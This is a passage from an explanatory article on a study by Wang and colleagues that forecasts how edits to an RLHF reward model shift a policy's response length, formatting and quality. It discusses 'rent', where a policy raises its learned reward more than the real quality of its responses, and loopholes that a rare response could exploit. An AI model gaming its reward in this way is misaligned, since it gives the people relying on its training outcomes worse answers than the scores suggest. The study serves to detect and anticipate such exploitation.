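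Both derivations are exact only in the limit of small changes. If the four responses start out equally likely, multiplying their probabilities by exp(0.1 × Δr) raises the average length by 1.75 tokens, as the formula predicts. At the optimum for β = 0.1, however, κ is 10 and the formula predicts a rise of 175 tokens. The true rise is 114, and it cannot exceed 150 because no response is longer than 400 tokens. Wang and colleagues do not bound this error, so experiments would have to show whether the forecast is good enough for real training runs.

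### Testing the forecast

For the experiment, they edited a reward model to raise or lower its reward for four features of a response: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. They took responses that had any of these features, made copies with one feature deleted, and retrained the reward model on the pairs with shifted labels. Raising or lowering the reward for each feature gives 16 possible combinations. They built eight, chosen so that they could separate the effects of the individual features. They also retrained a ninth reward model, the placebo, in the same way but with unchanged preferences.

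Training each of the six starting policies with each of these nine reward models gave the 54 runs counted earlier, each 200 steps long. Before any run, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models, and wrote down their final forecasts. Two of the eight edits made responses grow until 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit. The researchers excluded these two edits from the main analysis under a rule set in advance.

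The other six edits and four features give 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and the observed change always had that sign. For headers, list markers and length, the forecast explained 82% of the change, relative to a forecast of no change. Including the two dropped edits raises this to 83%, so dropping them did not inflate the result.

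The 20 directions were genuine predictions, but the 82% is partly a fit, because Wang and colleagues chose κ for each feature after seeing the results. A team with no earlier runs could predict which way each feature would move, but not how far.

A second test removed this advantage by keeping the values of κ from the first experiment. It used three of the starting policies and replaced the original reward model with one of three better ones, trained on more data or from a different base model. The forecast was right about all seven directions on which the three starting policies agreed, and it explained 66% of the change. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because replacing a reward model with a better one is what developers do most often, although it covers only nine combinations of policy and reward model. With GRPO, and with the rewards divided by their standard deviation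 for each prompt, the forecast was right about all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change, but κ was again fitted afterwards.

A more obvious method, which did worse, is to delete a feature from a response and take the fall in score as the reward for that feature. Forecasts from changes in these rewards also got the 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the change, and only 7% for length, compared with 84% for the covariance. Raising the reward for headers also raised the reward for longer responses, which tend to contain headers. The deletion method misses this side effect, which the covariance includes.

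The measured κ was between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that the formula for the optimum gives at β = 0.005. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained for 400 steps at three values of β. The initial response hardly depended on β, as the first derivation predicts. Increasing β from 0.0025 to 0.01 should have cut the final response to a quarter, but cut it only to about half. After edits that raised a price, the policies behaved as if the training algorithm added a small extra penalty, but after a price cut they did not. The formula for the optimum therefore predicts the size of the change poorly, so a team has to estimate κ from earlier runs with the same settings.

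A team that has done so can screen every edit with the same sample of about 3,200 responses. Each new reward model must score those responses, which takes about 3% of the scores in one training run. Without a training run, the team could discard edits that would make responses longer or add unwanted formatting. It would probably still miss a loophole that only one response in 100,000 exploits, because the covariance doesn't reflect behaviour that is absent from the sample.

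### When the forecast of quality reverses

Changes in response quality matter more than changes in length or formatting. Wang and colleagues measure quality with a gold reward, the average score from two stronger reward models. They call the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward "rent". If rent rises during training, the policy's learned reward is increasing more than the quality of its responses. Rent can be computed for each response, so the same covariance forecasts how it will change, without anyone having to specify in advance which features the policy will exploit.

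Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on rent with only one adjacent pair swapped, a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation for the gold reward was 0.89. By the last 40 steps, the correlation for rent was −0.77, so a team that had picked the edit with the best forecast would have ended up with one of the worst. The forecasts for length and formatting were still accurate at that point. Rescaling the rewards to give all the edits the same spread did not prevent the reversal, which also happened under GRPO.

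The three better reward models did not show this reversal. The forecast ranked them correctly at the start, and their order was the same at step 200. An analysis that Wang and colleagues added afterwards suggests a possible reason. The policies had been using headers heavily, and they moved farthest from their starting point after edits that cut the reward for headers. By step 200, their response to these cuts was two to three times the forecast. None of the three better reward models cut the reward for headers. In new runs to test this explanation, the policies again moved farther after a cut, but the gold reward did not fall with the distance, so the cause of the reversal is still unclear.

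They also applied the forecast to 13 earlier modifications of the reward, including length penalties and audits by a stronger judge. The rank correlation with the observed change in rent was between 0.91 and 0.99 up to step 150. The researchers already knew these outcomes when they designed the calculation, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests in which they fixed the forecasts in advance. For the gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. A team could have used the forecast to find the modifications that reduced the gap between the two rewards, but would have learned much less about which ones produced better answers.

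All these results come from one small model and one testbed. For longer runs, Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance on responses from a later checkpoint, because the incentive changes with the policy. In one set of runs, 400 steps after a price cut, the covariance had doubled at one value of β and changed sign at another. They can measure this change at a checkpoint but cannot yet predict it from the starting policy, so a team must do part of a run before it can forecast the end.
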